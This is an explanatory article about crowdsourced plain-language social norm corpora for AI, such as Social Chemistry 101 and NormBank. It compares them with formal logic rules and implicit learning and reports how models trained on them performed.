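# Crowdsourced plain-language norms for AI: between formal rules and implicit learning

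## Why write norms in plain language instead of logic, or leave them to learning?

A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, or usually do behave, in a given situation. People wait their turn in a queue, lower their voices in a library and keep the kitchen quiet before dawn, mostly without any law that requires it. Robots and software that work among people are subject to the same expectations, so their designers need a way to build the norms in. Two well-established methods are to write each norm as a formula in a logic and to let a program learn habits from data, without anyone writing the norms down. Since about 2020, researchers have developed another approach, in which they pay crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online for a fee per task, to write norms as ordinary sentences. The researchers collect hundreds of thousands of these sentences into a norm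 corpus, which they use to train or guide language models.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm more strictly, as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in some context that enough members of a community both follow and demand that others follow. Lining up to order coffee is a norm by this definition. Taking milk in coffee is common, but it counts as a preference because nobody insists that others do the same. The corpora are looser and include what people merely expect as well as what they insist on. Their entries are also descriptive. They report what people judge, and whether a machine ought to act on those judgements is a separate, prescriptive question.

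### The norm as a formula

"It is rude to run a blender at 5am" is the example with which Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, introduced their corpus. An engineer who wanted a kitchen robot to respect it could write it in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time:

G (earlyMorning → ¬blenderOn)

G means "at every time step from now on", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The atomic propositions earlyMorning and blenderOn are symbols that are either true or false at any moment. The whole formula means "at every moment, if it is early morning, the blender is off". The full list of atomic propositions is the formal vocabulary, and someone has to define it before anyone can write a rule.

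Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, worked out how a robot can act on formulas of this kind. Their simulated vacuum cleaner has four norms: keep all rooms clean, avoid being damaged, do not injure humans or let them be injured, and do not talk to people while they are speaking. The programmer describes the robot's world as a set of states, gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and labels every state with the symbols that are true in it. A standard algorithm turns each formula into a small automaton that reads the labels step by step and tracks whether the norm still holds. The planner runs the automata alongside the model of the world and searches for the course of action most likely to satisfy all the norms.

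Sometimes no course of action can satisfy every norm. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, two duties that nobody can fulfil together imply that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by giving each norm a weight and letting the robot temporarily suspend a norm, with a penalty proportional to its weight. Keeping rooms clean has a weight of 1, not interrupting 5, avoiding damage 200 and not injuring humans 40,000. With these weights, the robot would interrupt someone to prevent an injury.

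A norm in this form is inspectable. People can read it if they know the notation, and they can edit it with predictable effect. If they redefine earlyMorning to end at 8am instead of 7am, the planner will keep the blender off for one more hour. They can also trace a decision to the norm behind it, because in this design keeping or suspending a norm is an action in the plan, like moving or vacuuming.

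Formulas handle surprises poorly. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that a large program is brittle when it meets problems "not foreseen by its builders". A formal norm can be brittle in three ways.

The vocabulary may lack a symbol that the rule needs. If it has symbols for the hour and the blender but none for thin walls, the planner represents a remote farmhouse and a flat with a baby asleep next door as the same state. Rewriting the rule cannot separate them until somebody adds a symbol for thin walls and a way to detect them.

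A formal rule can also fail because its author forgot an exception, even when the system has a symbol for every relevant fact. For example, a patient who can swallow only blended food might wake up hungry at 5am. The system has symbols for the diet and the hunger, but nobody wrote an exception for them. Most everyday norms are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but can lapse when further facts come in.

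The remaining failure is in detection. A system can misapply a correct rule because its clock is still on winter time or because it mistakes the sound of a hairdryer for a blender. In 2019 Malle and colleagues judged that artificial agents could not yet recognise the relations that make up a social context, such as who is doing what in which role. Machine perception has improved a great deal since, but applying a formula correctly still depends on accurate labels.

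Engineers can avoid writing some formulas themselves by inferring them from behaviour. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for rules that fit an agent's conduct, using a penalty for violations as one measure of fit. However, the search only combines symbols that somebody chose beforehand, so it cannot add a missing one. Research on the formal approach continues. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025) starts from a case similar to the blender example: outside of timed alerts, Google Assistant does not represent the norm against giving a weather report while its user is asleep, or the reason for that norm.

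### The norm in a model's weights

A language model can acquire the blender norm through implicit learning, without anyone writing it as a rule. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts text, including text about neighbours, noise and sleep. Given the words "Running a blender at 5am is", the trained model puts a higher probability on "rude" than on "thoughtful", and the norm exists in the model only as that tendency. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, credit implicit learning with almost all the success of modern AI and call the older attempt to put intelligence into logical rules "astonishingly brittle".

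Implicit learning can handle details that nobody foresaw, which is where the formula does worst. A user can mention thin walls in the description, and those words will have appeared in many of the model's training texts. But a learned norm is hard to inspect because the weights contain no sentence to read. A person can only question the model about 5am, noon or an empty house, and guess the rule from its answers. To change the norm, engineers have to train the model further, which may also shift its answers to other questions. Tracing an answer to its cause is even harder, because any reason the model gives when asked is another output of the same weights and may not be what determined the answer.

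Malle and colleagues similarly objected that robots that learn from observation or reward "cannot express what they have learned" and cannot tell a norm from a habit. For example, beachgoers queue at the ice-cream stand and then eat what they bought, but only the queuing follows a norm. Prohibitions are harder to observe, since a person who obeys one usually does nothing visible. The objection predates today's language models and only partly applies to them, because they learn from text, where people state norms and complain about those who break them.

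### The norm as a sentence

Plain language is appealing for norms because anyone who reads English can read, correct or delete a statement like "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" without first agreeing on a vocabulary. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a corpus that records the circumstances in which a norm stops applying, uses plain language for its flexibility and expressive range.

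The choice between sentences and logic came up earlier, in work on common sense. In 1984 Doug Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a hand-built store of everyday knowledge in a formal language. They hoped to cure programs' brittleness by giving them general knowledge to use when their specialized knowledge ran out. This meant choosing in advance the categories "with which to carve up the world" (Lenat, 1995) and resolving ambiguities that English speakers never notice. For example, Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings of the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might be short in absolute terms, short compared with those of other water birds, or small relative to the grebe's body. The intended meaning was that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than a typical water bird does. Cyc needed a separate relation for each meaning.

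The precision of formal logic makes a system much easier to inspect. Lenat and Marcus (2023) point out in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that a system like Cyc can show its whole line of reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge. They also concede that a logic expressive enough for anything people can put into English makes inference far too slow, so most systems use a less expressive one. They report that Cyc has ways around this problem.

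Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used plain English instead of a formal language. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, considered Cyc's language but rejected it because ordinary volunteers could not be expected to learn it. The project's website asked them for sentences that "even a child could understand", and about 8,000 people supplied some 400,000 pieces of knowledge. The reasoning was also done in English. A program matched patterns in the sentences to derive new ones, so that it could use statements about pets and veterinarians to turn the search query "My cat is sick" into "call a veterinarian". Anybody could read the steps and spot a bad one, such as the step from "Bob drove" to "Bob owns the car", which one of Singh's sample rules allows. Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Singh gave the program rules for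 rewriting "The chicken is ready to eat" so that the chicken either eats or gets eaten, but conceded that picking the right reading generally takes more context and more common sense.

ConceptNet, which grew out of the project, combines plain language with formal structure by linking everyday words and phrases through a small set of labelled relations such as "IsA".

### Asking people for norms

Common sense of this kind is more about everyday objects, such as hairdryers and sandwiches, than about manners. The step to norms owes much to research on robots. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, argued that to work as a social partner, a robot must be able to learn norms and activate the right ones in each context. Malle's group asked the public which norms those are.

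Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw four of eight pictures, which included a library, a beach and a restaurant, and had up to a minute per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". Two assistants grouped answers that differed only in wording, such as "read" and "read a book", and the researchers took the ten most common norms of each type for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. These figures depend on the choice of scenes, since a library and a reading room would have shared more norms than a library and a beach. Still, they suggest that a short list of general rules would miss most of the norms people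 have in mind in a particular place.

In a second experiment, 100 people saw a scene and answered yes or no to ready-made norms. Nearly everyone accepted the prescriptions that belonged to the scene, but they also accepted about half of those the researchers had taken from other scenes. People evidently agree to many norms they would not have thought of themselves, so the wording of the question partly determines which norms a collection contains.

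Malle and colleagues planned to convert the English answers into a table for a robot, giving each action in each context a strength between −1 (strictly forbidden) and +1 (strictly required). For a nurse's assistant, the table might start with "be quiet in a patient's room" and later gain a separate entry for when the patient asks a question. They expected such a robot to mistake its context, lack some of the norms for it, or give a norm the wrong strength. The first two are the detection failure and the unlisted exception discussed earlier. In later norm corpora, the norms remain sentences, and a language model interprets them.

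### The hope and two doubts

The hope is that people can read, edit and trace a norm written in plain language, and that the model has enough common sense to apply it in situations the crowdworker never thought of, such as a flat with thin walls.

One objection is that plain-language norms are too vague to check. The word "rude" doesn't specify how much the norm should weigh against a patient's hunger, and "5am" stands in for unmentioned sleeping neighbours. If an English remark about a bird's wings has six readings, a remark about manners probably has more. People can predict the effect of editing a norm only if they can predict how the model will interpret it. On this view, the corpus looks inspectable, but the model's weights still determine the decisions.

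The opposite doubt is that capable models do not need a corpus of norms. A current language model can explain without one why using the blender at that hour is a bad idea, and suggest making the smoothie the night before. Jiang and colleagues found that general training left models short of human moral judgement, and concluded that machines need explicit moral teaching. But the newest general model in their comparison was GPT-4, from 2023, and models have improved a lot since.

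A weak model may misread a plain-language norm, and a model strong enough to read it well has probably learned the norm already. Written norms are therefore most useful where general knowledge gives the wrong answer. In a building full of night-shift workers, for example, noon is the time to avoid running a blender.

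## What does Social Chemistry 101 record, and how was it built?

Around 2020, language models did not reliably treat a blender at dawn as a nuisance. In a talk about their corpus, Forbes and colleagues showed how two OpenAI models continued the words "Today my roommate used the blender at 5am! I was…". GPT-2 XL, from 2019, described a narrator in happy disbelief who found it "so amazing". In one continuation by GPT-3, from 2020, the narrator banged on the door and yelled for quiet. In another, the narrator was so excited that they got up for a run and wept with joy. GPT-3 had evidently picked up the norm from its training text, but only some of its continuations reflected it.

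Forbes and colleagues had crowdworkers read 104,000 one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations and write 292,000 rules-of-thumb about them. A rule-of-thumb is a one-sentence norm that judges an action. The workers also filled in a form about each rule, including how many people would agree with it and whether the action is legal. Forbes and colleagues count more than 4.5 million labels and short texts on these forms.

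### Where the situations came from

The situations come from four sources. About 32,000 are titles of posts on r/confessions, a Reddit forum where people admit things they have done. Another 30,000 are titles from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. A further 30,000 are single sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories. The remaining 12,000 are headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby, such as "Pushy party guests make themselves too much at home".

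Except for ROCStories, these sources all focus on problems. People write to Dear Abby, for example, when something is wrong, so the corpus probably covers quarrels between partners, relatives and neighbours better than routine activities such as a visit to the post office.

Titles also leave out facts that can reverse a judgement. The r/AmITheAsshole titles come from *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), which reproduces a post called "Closing the door in a salespersons face?". In the full text, the writer already has insurance, sees from the visitor's uniform that he sells it, and says "Sorry, not interested" before closing the door. All seven readers who voted thought the salesperson was in the wrong. A crowdworker who saw only the title might well have written that it is rude to close a door in someone's face.

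### How workers wrote the rules

For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules. Each rule had to be inspired by the situation but make sense to someone who had never read it. It also had to combine a judgement, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay", with the action being judged. If a worker wrote several rules, each had to express a different idea, so "it's good to be quiet at night" could not be followed by "it's bad to be noisy at night". The corpus averages 2.8 rules per situation.

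Workers also had to write rules that were neither too vague nor too specific. For "my roommate ran the blender at 5am", Forbes and colleagues give the rule "it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping". "It's bad to be inconsiderate" would be too vague to help judge the situation, and a rule about this particular roommate would not apply to anyone else's.

The level of detail affects how well a rule works in situations nobody foresaw. In a building full of night-shift workers, where the 5am rule fails, the rule about sleeping people still gives the right answer. It also covers hairdryers and drums, because it contains the reason for the norm instead of a time of day that usually goes with it. However, the model applying the rule still has to be told or infer who is asleep.

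The rules are plain text, so anyone can run a text search on them. Forbes and colleagues searched for "smok" and found, among others, "You should not smoke inside", "It's okay to ask someone not to smoke in your car" and "Depending on where you live, there's nothing wrong with a little recreational smoke." The last rule includes a condition, but the form workers filled in has no field for conditions, so a program can find the condition only by interpreting the sentence.

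### Four rules about one punch

One of the situations is "Punching a friend who stole from me". It led to these rules:

- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is bad to betray a friend.
- It is OK to want to take revenge.

The rules about stealing and betrayal are about the friend, while the other two are about the narrator. The four rules cover most of what a sensible person would bring up in discussing the punch. They support different judgments of it but don't strictly contradict each other, since people can want revenge without hitting anyone.

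In other situations, the rules conflict more directly. When a narrator asks her boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex, one rule is "It's okay to ask your significant other to stop doing something you're uncomfortable with" and another is "It's not right to tell another person who to spend time with". The two may be compatible in principle, because asking differs from telling, but in most relationships the request would fall under both.

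Forbes and colleagues kept such conflicts and did not rank the rules, because they wanted to record how a situation looks from several points of view. A ranking would also need facts that the one-line situations lack. Whether the theft excuses the punch depends on what the friend took, how hard the punch was and whether anyone could have called the police instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz could give a fixed weight to each of their vacuum cleaner's four norms, but no single weight would suit "It is unacceptable to injure a person", which covers both a bruise and a fractured skull.

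The drawback is that the corpus contains no overall judgment of the punch. A person can read every consideration in it, but a model or another person needs some other method to weigh them against each other.

### What the labels add

After writing a rule, workers broke it down on a form. They copied out the action and the judgement separately, then chose from fixed lists of options. Forbes and colleagues count 12 dimensions in all. The table below shows most of the multiple-choice ones. The last column gives plausible answers for the rule "It is unacceptable to injure a person", not the corpus's own entry.

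| Label | Options | Plausible answer for the punch |
|---|---|---|
| Category | morality or ethics; social norms; advice; "it is what it is" | morality or ethics |
| Moral foundation | care/harm; fairness/cheating; loyalty/betrayal; authority/subversion; sanctity/degradation | care/harm |
| Anticipated agreement | under 1%; about 5–25%; about 50%; about 75–90%; over 99% | about 75–90% |
| Person the rule is about | any character in the situation, or no one listed | narrator |
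| Social judgement | five steps from very bad to very good | very bad |
| Cultural pressure | five steps from strong pressure against to strong pressure for | strong pressure against |
| Legality | illegal; tolerated; legal | illegal |
| Taking the action | five steps from explicitly not to explicit | explicit |

The moral foundations come from a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. A rule can involve more than one foundation. For example, a rule against betraying a friend mainly concerns loyalty, but it may also concern harm.

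The labels record differences that the word "bad" would hide. For the situation "wanting to call the cops on my neighbors", they mark stealing from the neighbours as illegal, making trouble in the neighbourhood as something people tolerate, and not being friends with the neighbours as legal and culturally left to each person's discretion. A program with only the sentences would have to infer these differences from the wording. Another label identifies the person each rule applies to. Without it, a program could easily apply the rule against stealing to the narrator, who stole nothing.

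*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the corpus's anticipated-agreement labels to separate contested norms, which workers expected about half of people or fewer to share, from consensus norms. This gave 4,678 contested situations, in which a shift in a model's judgement should be easiest to see. The sentences alone would not have allowed this, since "It's fine to stay friends with an ex" and "People should not steal from others" sound equally certain.

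Anticipated agreement is a worker's guess about other people's opinions, and most rules have only one worker's guess. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people often overestimate how widely others share their views. The study put the agreement question to 11 language models from 2023 and 2024, using 400 rules that 50 workers each had labelled. With the answer options laid out in a table, the best models landed about half a step from the workers' most common answer on the five-step scale. How the prompt presented the options mattered a lot. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was less than one step off with the bare options and about two and a half steps off when the prompt added descriptions of them. The workers' answers date from between November 2019 and May 2020, when Forbes and colleagues collected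 the corpus.

The form attaches a small set of fixed labels to each sentence. People can filter and count these labels like symbols in a logic, while the sentence holds the detail that the labels can't express. But the labels describe the action in general, and the form has no field for when a judgement stops applying. A worker who thinks it is fine to injure an attacker in self-defence has to include that exception in the rule itself or write another rule.

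### Teaching a model to write rules

Forbes and colleagues then tested whether a model could produce rules for situations that no worker had seen. They further trained existing language models, including GPT-2, on the corpus and called the result the Neural Norm Transformer.

If s is a situation, r a rule and b the list of labels for that rule, the model learns the probability of a rule and its labels given the situation, which breaks down into two factors:

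p(r, b | s) = p(b | s) × p(r | s, b)

The first factor is the probability of the labels given the situation. The second is the probability of the rule given the situation and the labels. A language model can learn both as next-word prediction. The situation, the labels and the rule form a single string, with special markers between the parts, and the model predicts each item from everything before it. The probability of a rule with n words is therefore a product:

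p(r | s, b) = p(r₁ | s, b) × p(r₂ | s, b, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | s, b, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability the model gives to the workers' rules and labels. The same model was also trained on related tasks, such as writing a rule without labels and labelling a rule after it is written rather than before.

The trained model can write rules in two ways. In free generation, it gets only the situation and generates the labels and a rule to match. In controlled generation, a person sets the labels and the model writes a rule that fits them. For example, given "wanting to call the cops on my neighbors" and the label "bad", it should write something like "it's rude to call the cops on your neighbors". Given the label "expected" instead, it might write "It is expected that you report crimes".

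Controlled generation is a simple test of whether people can edit a norm with predictable effect. If someone changes one label, the generated sentence should change to match. Human raters judged each generated rule's relevance to its situation and labeled its attributes. Forbes and colleagues compared the raters' labels with those the model had generated or been given, using F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of correct labels its output included.

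The best models scored about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance. Their label scores varied much more, with F1 ranging from 0.28 to 0.91 depending on the attribute. In their talk, Forbes and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.67 for free generation and 0.63 for controlled generation. So the 2020 models wrote rules that fitted the situation but did not reliably match the requested labels.

The models averaged only slightly higher with labels they chose themselves than with labels they were given. If their main problem had been following given labels, the gap should have been much larger, so the connection between label and sentence was weak in both cases. Some of the shortfall also comes from the measure, because two people who label the same rule often disagree, and no model could have matched both.

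High relevance did not guarantee a good rule either. For "tattooing my boyfriend while he was sleeping", the rule in the corpus is about leaving a permanent mark on someone without their consent. The model wrote "It's wrong to do something that could hurt your significant other." That is relevant and true, but it misses the main objection and would apply equally to a careless remark. In the talk, this output got a C+ for being too generic. The model did better with a narrator who paid off her husband's loans without asking. Its rule was that partners should agree on how to handle the family finances, which is arguably closer to the point than the worker's "You should help out your partner financially."

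Models now need far less training data to write norms. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with nine billion parameters on only 1,290 examples to write the norms that apply to a scenario in a given culture. A smaller model, whose weights stayed fixed, then read these norms before answering the user. On SafeWorld, a set of questions with reference norms, 52.4% of the smaller model's answers reflected at least one reference norm without the generated norms, and 76.8% did with them. But norms from the same writer before training had already raised this to 72.7%. Training improved precision more, raising the average share of an answer's normative claims that matched the reference from 43.4% to 53.2%. Even that gain is uncertain, because in a sample of 50 scenarios scored by hand, an untrained norm writer with three examples in its prompt did slightly better than the trained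 one on both measures.

### Moral Stories, ETHICS and Scruples

Three other collections from 2020 cover similar ground, and they treat disagreement differently.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) used rules from Social Chemistry 101 as writing prompts, selecting them by category label and leaving out controversial and neutral ones. Crowdworkers turned the prompts into 12,000 stories. Each has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, a person's intention, an action that respects the norm, an action that breaks it, and a consequence of each action. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. He can walk her on a leash for an hour, or let her run free, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian. The stories can be used to test whether a written norm helps a model judge an action. On stories with unusual norms, a classifier was right 84% of the time when given only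 the action and 92% when also given the norm.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, a dataset built to test models' moral knowledge. Its commonsense section has about 10,000 short scenarios written by crowdworkers and 11,000 longer ones from Reddit. Models must predict whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios on which people disagreed, and kept a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them agreed. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although they acknowledge that a firefighter might have a good reason. Using only clear-cut cases makes the test cleaner, but it leaves out the situations where people most need to know that opinions differ. They also tested whether their models could distinguish about 1,000 contentious scenarios from clear ones,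 and the models scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Scruples, the source of the salesperson story, records how much people disagree. It contains 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmITheAsshole with 626,714 votes on who was in the wrong, and models must predict how the votes split. Lourie and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare 10,000 pairs of actions and choose the less ethical one, which provides a kind of ranking that Social Chemistry 101 lacks. In one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The widely accepted norm of silence in a library would not alone have predicted their choice.

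According to *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements, was trained on Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS, Moral Stories and a corpus about social bias.

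## How does NormBank write down exceptions?

A rule-of-thumb usually leaves out the conditions under which it holds, so a model trained on such rules has to guess them. Ziems and colleagues found that Delphi, which was trained partly on Social Chemistry 101, judged it inappropriate to yell and clench your fists or to ask someone personal questions about their sex life. These judgments are right in most situations, but people yell and clench their fists on roller coasters, and doctors ask about patients' sex lives at routine check-ups. NormBank includes both exceptions.

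### Norms that lapse

To show how a defeasible norm lapses, Ziems and colleagues give the example of a waiter and a soda. It is normally fine for a waiter to drink soda, and it is normally fine to drink soda while working, but it is not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. An engineer might try to write this as three formulas, in which ∧ means "and":

waiter → mayDrinkSoda

working → mayDrinkSoda

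(waiter ∧ working) → ¬mayDrinkSoda

For a waiter on shift, the upper two formulas give permission and the bottom one denies it, so they contradict each other. Classical logic cannot solve this by dropping the permission, because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. If Γ is a set of premises, φ a conclusion and ψ any new premise, then:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ

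The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and Γ ∪ {ψ} is the old set of premises with ψ added. Everyday reasoning about norms is non-monotonic. For example, someone who hears that the waiter is on shift takes back a conclusion that was reasonable before.

Logicians have built non-monotonic logics for this kind of reasoning. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a classic example. Tweety is a bird, so Tweety presumably flies, but anyone who learns that Tweety is a penguin drops that conclusion. In default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, an engineer can write "birds fly" as an assumption that holds unless something else rules it out. The conclusion is then withdrawn automatically, but somebody still has to write down that penguins don't fly. Social norms have an enormous number of such exceptions, and NormBank is an attempt to collect a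 large part of them.

### The parts of a scene

Ziems and colleagues describe circumstances with a scheme called SCENE, short for Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette. The scheme follows the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 compared social life to theatre, with people playing roles in front of an audience. A constraint is one condition on the scene, such as "the person's role is barista".

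| Part of the scene | What it covers | Examples | Options in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | the kind of place | café, bus, casino | 129 |
| Environment | conditions in that place | crowded, freezing, Lunar New Year, adults only | 404 |
| Role | the part someone plays there | barista, customer | 928 |
| Attribute | a property of a person | age bracket, religion, diet, dizziness | 578 |
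| Behaviour | what someone does | drinking coffee, checking in | about 113 per setting |

The settings come from ConceptNet and a collection of film scenes, and the environment and attribute options come largely from research on how norms form. The researchers got the roles by giving GPT-3 prompts such as "Some roles at a casino:" and kept an average of 5.5 roles per setting. GPT-3 also suggested the behaviours, including deliberately unexpected ones. A good part of NormBank's vocabulary therefore came from what a model had learned implicitly, before any crowdworker saw it. Workers could type in their own terms, and about three in ten constraints use a value that was not on the menus.

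### Starting from the behaviour

Forbes and colleagues showed workers a situation and asked for norms. NormBank's workers instead received a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and had to find circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting there is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient who is checking in, but neither condition applies to a patient rinsing after a filling.

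Working in this order brings out cases that few people would mention unprompted. Someone listing norms for a dentist's office would probably start with arriving on time and might never think of spitting. This order also produces contrasts, where changing one detail changes the label for the same behaviour. For example, customers in a café normally drink coffee, but a barista on shift should not.

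Workers joined their constraints with AND and OR, which takes some care. One question in the qualification test was about eating shrimp in a restaurant, and it told workers to assume that Judaism, Hinduism, vegan diets and vegetarian diets all rule it out. A worker who joins these four constraints with AND to describe when eating shrimp is unexpected makes a mistake, because the result covers only people who are Jewish, Hindu, vegan and vegetarian at the same time. The constraints need OR. To describe when eating shrimp is okay, the worker should negate each constraint and join them with AND. This is an instance of De Morgan's law, in which ∨ means "or":

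¬(A ∨ B) = ¬A ∧ ¬B

Many Hindus do eat shrimp, so the test question could have used an exception of its own.

Singh had rejected Cyc's formal language for Open Mind Common Sense because it was too hard for volunteers. Ziems and colleagues got crowdworkers to write a simple kind of logic, but the workers needed drop-down menus, the six-question test, and 75 to 200 words of personal feedback on each of 2,502 practice submissions. Workers earned a median of $30 an hour, including a bonus for every extra constraint. The bonus encouraged detail but also gave workers a reason to add conditions that make no difference.

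### One entry in full

One of the entries covers smoking a cigar in a limousine. Its label is "okay", and it has four constraints joined by AND:

| Subject of the constraint | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Other person's age bracket | is not | gradeschooler or younger |
| Other person's attitude towards smoking | is not | bothered by smoke |
| Smoker's age bracket | is | adult |
| Limousine rules | is not | forbids smoking |

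Translating the entry into logic is easy:

(¬youngChild(other) ∧ ¬botheredBySmoke(other) ∧ adult(smoker) ∧ ¬smokingForbidden) → okay(smokeCigar)

This looks much like the formula for the blender. Ziems and colleagues call NormBank "a collection of logical operations on unique constraints". When a label applied under any of several sets of constraints, workers joined the sets with OR, which gives the general form (c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₃ ∧ c₄ ∧ c₅) ∨ …, where each c is a constraint. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form. Any combination of AND, OR and NOT can be rewritten in this form, though the result can be very long. The researchers acknowledge that some situations would need more constraints than a person could reasonably formulate or a language model could take as input.

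NormBank differs from a formal rule mainly in using ordinary English phrases as its terms. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot planner would need a symbol for "bothered by smoke", while a language model could apply the English phrase to a passenger who coughs and opens the window. The model would still have to detect the cough. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from a team that includes Ziems, tests this part of the problem with video. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the norm of keeping a safe distance conflicts with the norm of helping.

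An entry like this is easier to inspect than a rule-of-thumb. To protect teenagers from the smoke as well, someone can change the other person's age bracket and leave the remaining conditions alone. If a program advises against the cigar, its owner can check the four conditions one by one.

But the entry covers only the exceptions its author thought of. If the limousine is following a hearse, or a passenger is using an oxygen tank, all four conditions may still hold, and a program that applied the entry literally would approve the cigar. A single entry is as monotonic as a classical formula. NormBank's non-monotonicity comes from having several entries for the same behaviour, which can overlap, as the rules about the waiter do. People would apply the more specific rule, but the entries have no field for priority, so the program or the model has to supply that principle.

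The three labels also don't separate social rules from probability, a distinction that matters to a robot. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people very probably do, and "unexpected" covers both what is taboo and what is merely improbable. In one entry, growing tomatoes in a garden is unexpected if the temperature is freezing and the person isn't using a greenhouse. Doing so would kill the tomatoes but wouldn't offend anyone. In another, it is unexpected for a barista to talk about sex at a café, where customers might well complain. Social Chemistry 101 separates such cases with its labels for legality and cultural pressure, but NormBank leaves readers to tell them apart.

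### What models learned from the entries

NormBank contains 155,000 norms covering 70,000 distinct situations, with an average of 2.63 constraints per norm. This is a small fraction of the possible situations. The menus allow more than 536,000 pairings of one role with one attribute, even without a setting or a time of day. Ziems and colleagues therefore tested whether models could extend the collection. Most of the models were small and old even by the standards of 2023, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

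In the classification test, a model received a setting, a behaviour and a set of constraints and had to choose between expected, okay and unexpected. No pair of setting and behaviour in the test had appeared in training. The best model was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 with 125 million parameters, which reached an F1 of 72.1 out of 100 and chose the right label 75.4% of the time. It had clearly learned something about how circumstances change norms, but it would get about one label in four wrong, by the workers' standard, if used to fill in new entries.

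In the generation test, the model was given a setting, a behaviour and a label, and had to write constraints that made the label correct. Human evaluators judged 46% of the situations from BART, the best of the models trained on NormBank, to be correct, compared with 55% of those that workers had written. A late version of GPT-3 reached 61% with only seven examples in its prompt and no training on NormBank.

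Ziems and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 scored well partly because it stuck to typical cases. Its output said only that a homeowner would be expected to leave a backyard gate open, while BART's added that the homeowner was working outside. GPT-3's version is harder to dispute but less useful, since homeowners often keep their gates shut. GPT-3 also made odd mistakes. For when drinking milk on an athletic field is unexpected, it gave a jumble of conditions about coaches, hydration and warm weather, while BART gave the case of athletes in the middle of playing.

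The researchers also tested whether training on NormBank helps a model with other moral questions. They trained the RoBERTa classifier further on Scruples and compared it with a RoBERTa model trained on Scruples alone. On Dilemmas, the task of choosing the less ethical of two actions, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 71.1%. On Anecdotes, the task of judging who was in the wrong, it rose from 68.3% to 68.7%.

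The gain on Dilemmas is large, but it probably has little to do with exceptions. The model improved almost as much, to 70.9%, when the researchers first trained it on Social IQa instead, a quiz about people's motives and reactions that has no list of norms and no constraints. Practice with nearly any kind of social situation seems to have helped a small model.

### Exceptions as ordinary sentences

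People can also write an exception as a plain sentence, without any menus. Rudinger and colleagues did this for about 10,000 norms drawn at random from Social Chemistry 101. For each norm, five workers each wrote a "strengthener" that supports it, prompted by "especially if…", and a "weakener" that undermines it, prompted by "unless…". For "You should help your family with funeral expenses", a strengthener is that the family has asked you to chip in, and a weakener is that you can't afford it. The norms part of the dataset, called δ-SOCIAL, has roughly 49,000 strengtheners and 46,000 weakeners.

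Telling strengtheners from weakeners was easy. RoBERTa was right 86.2% of the time, and people were right 87.6% of the time. However, a version of RoBERTa that saw only the update, without the norm, was still right 71.6% of the time, compared with 51.6% for always choosing the more common answer. The wording of an update was often enough to identify its type, perhaps because weakeners more often mention trouble such as poverty or abuse. Part of RoBERTa's score therefore reflects how the workers phrased their updates.

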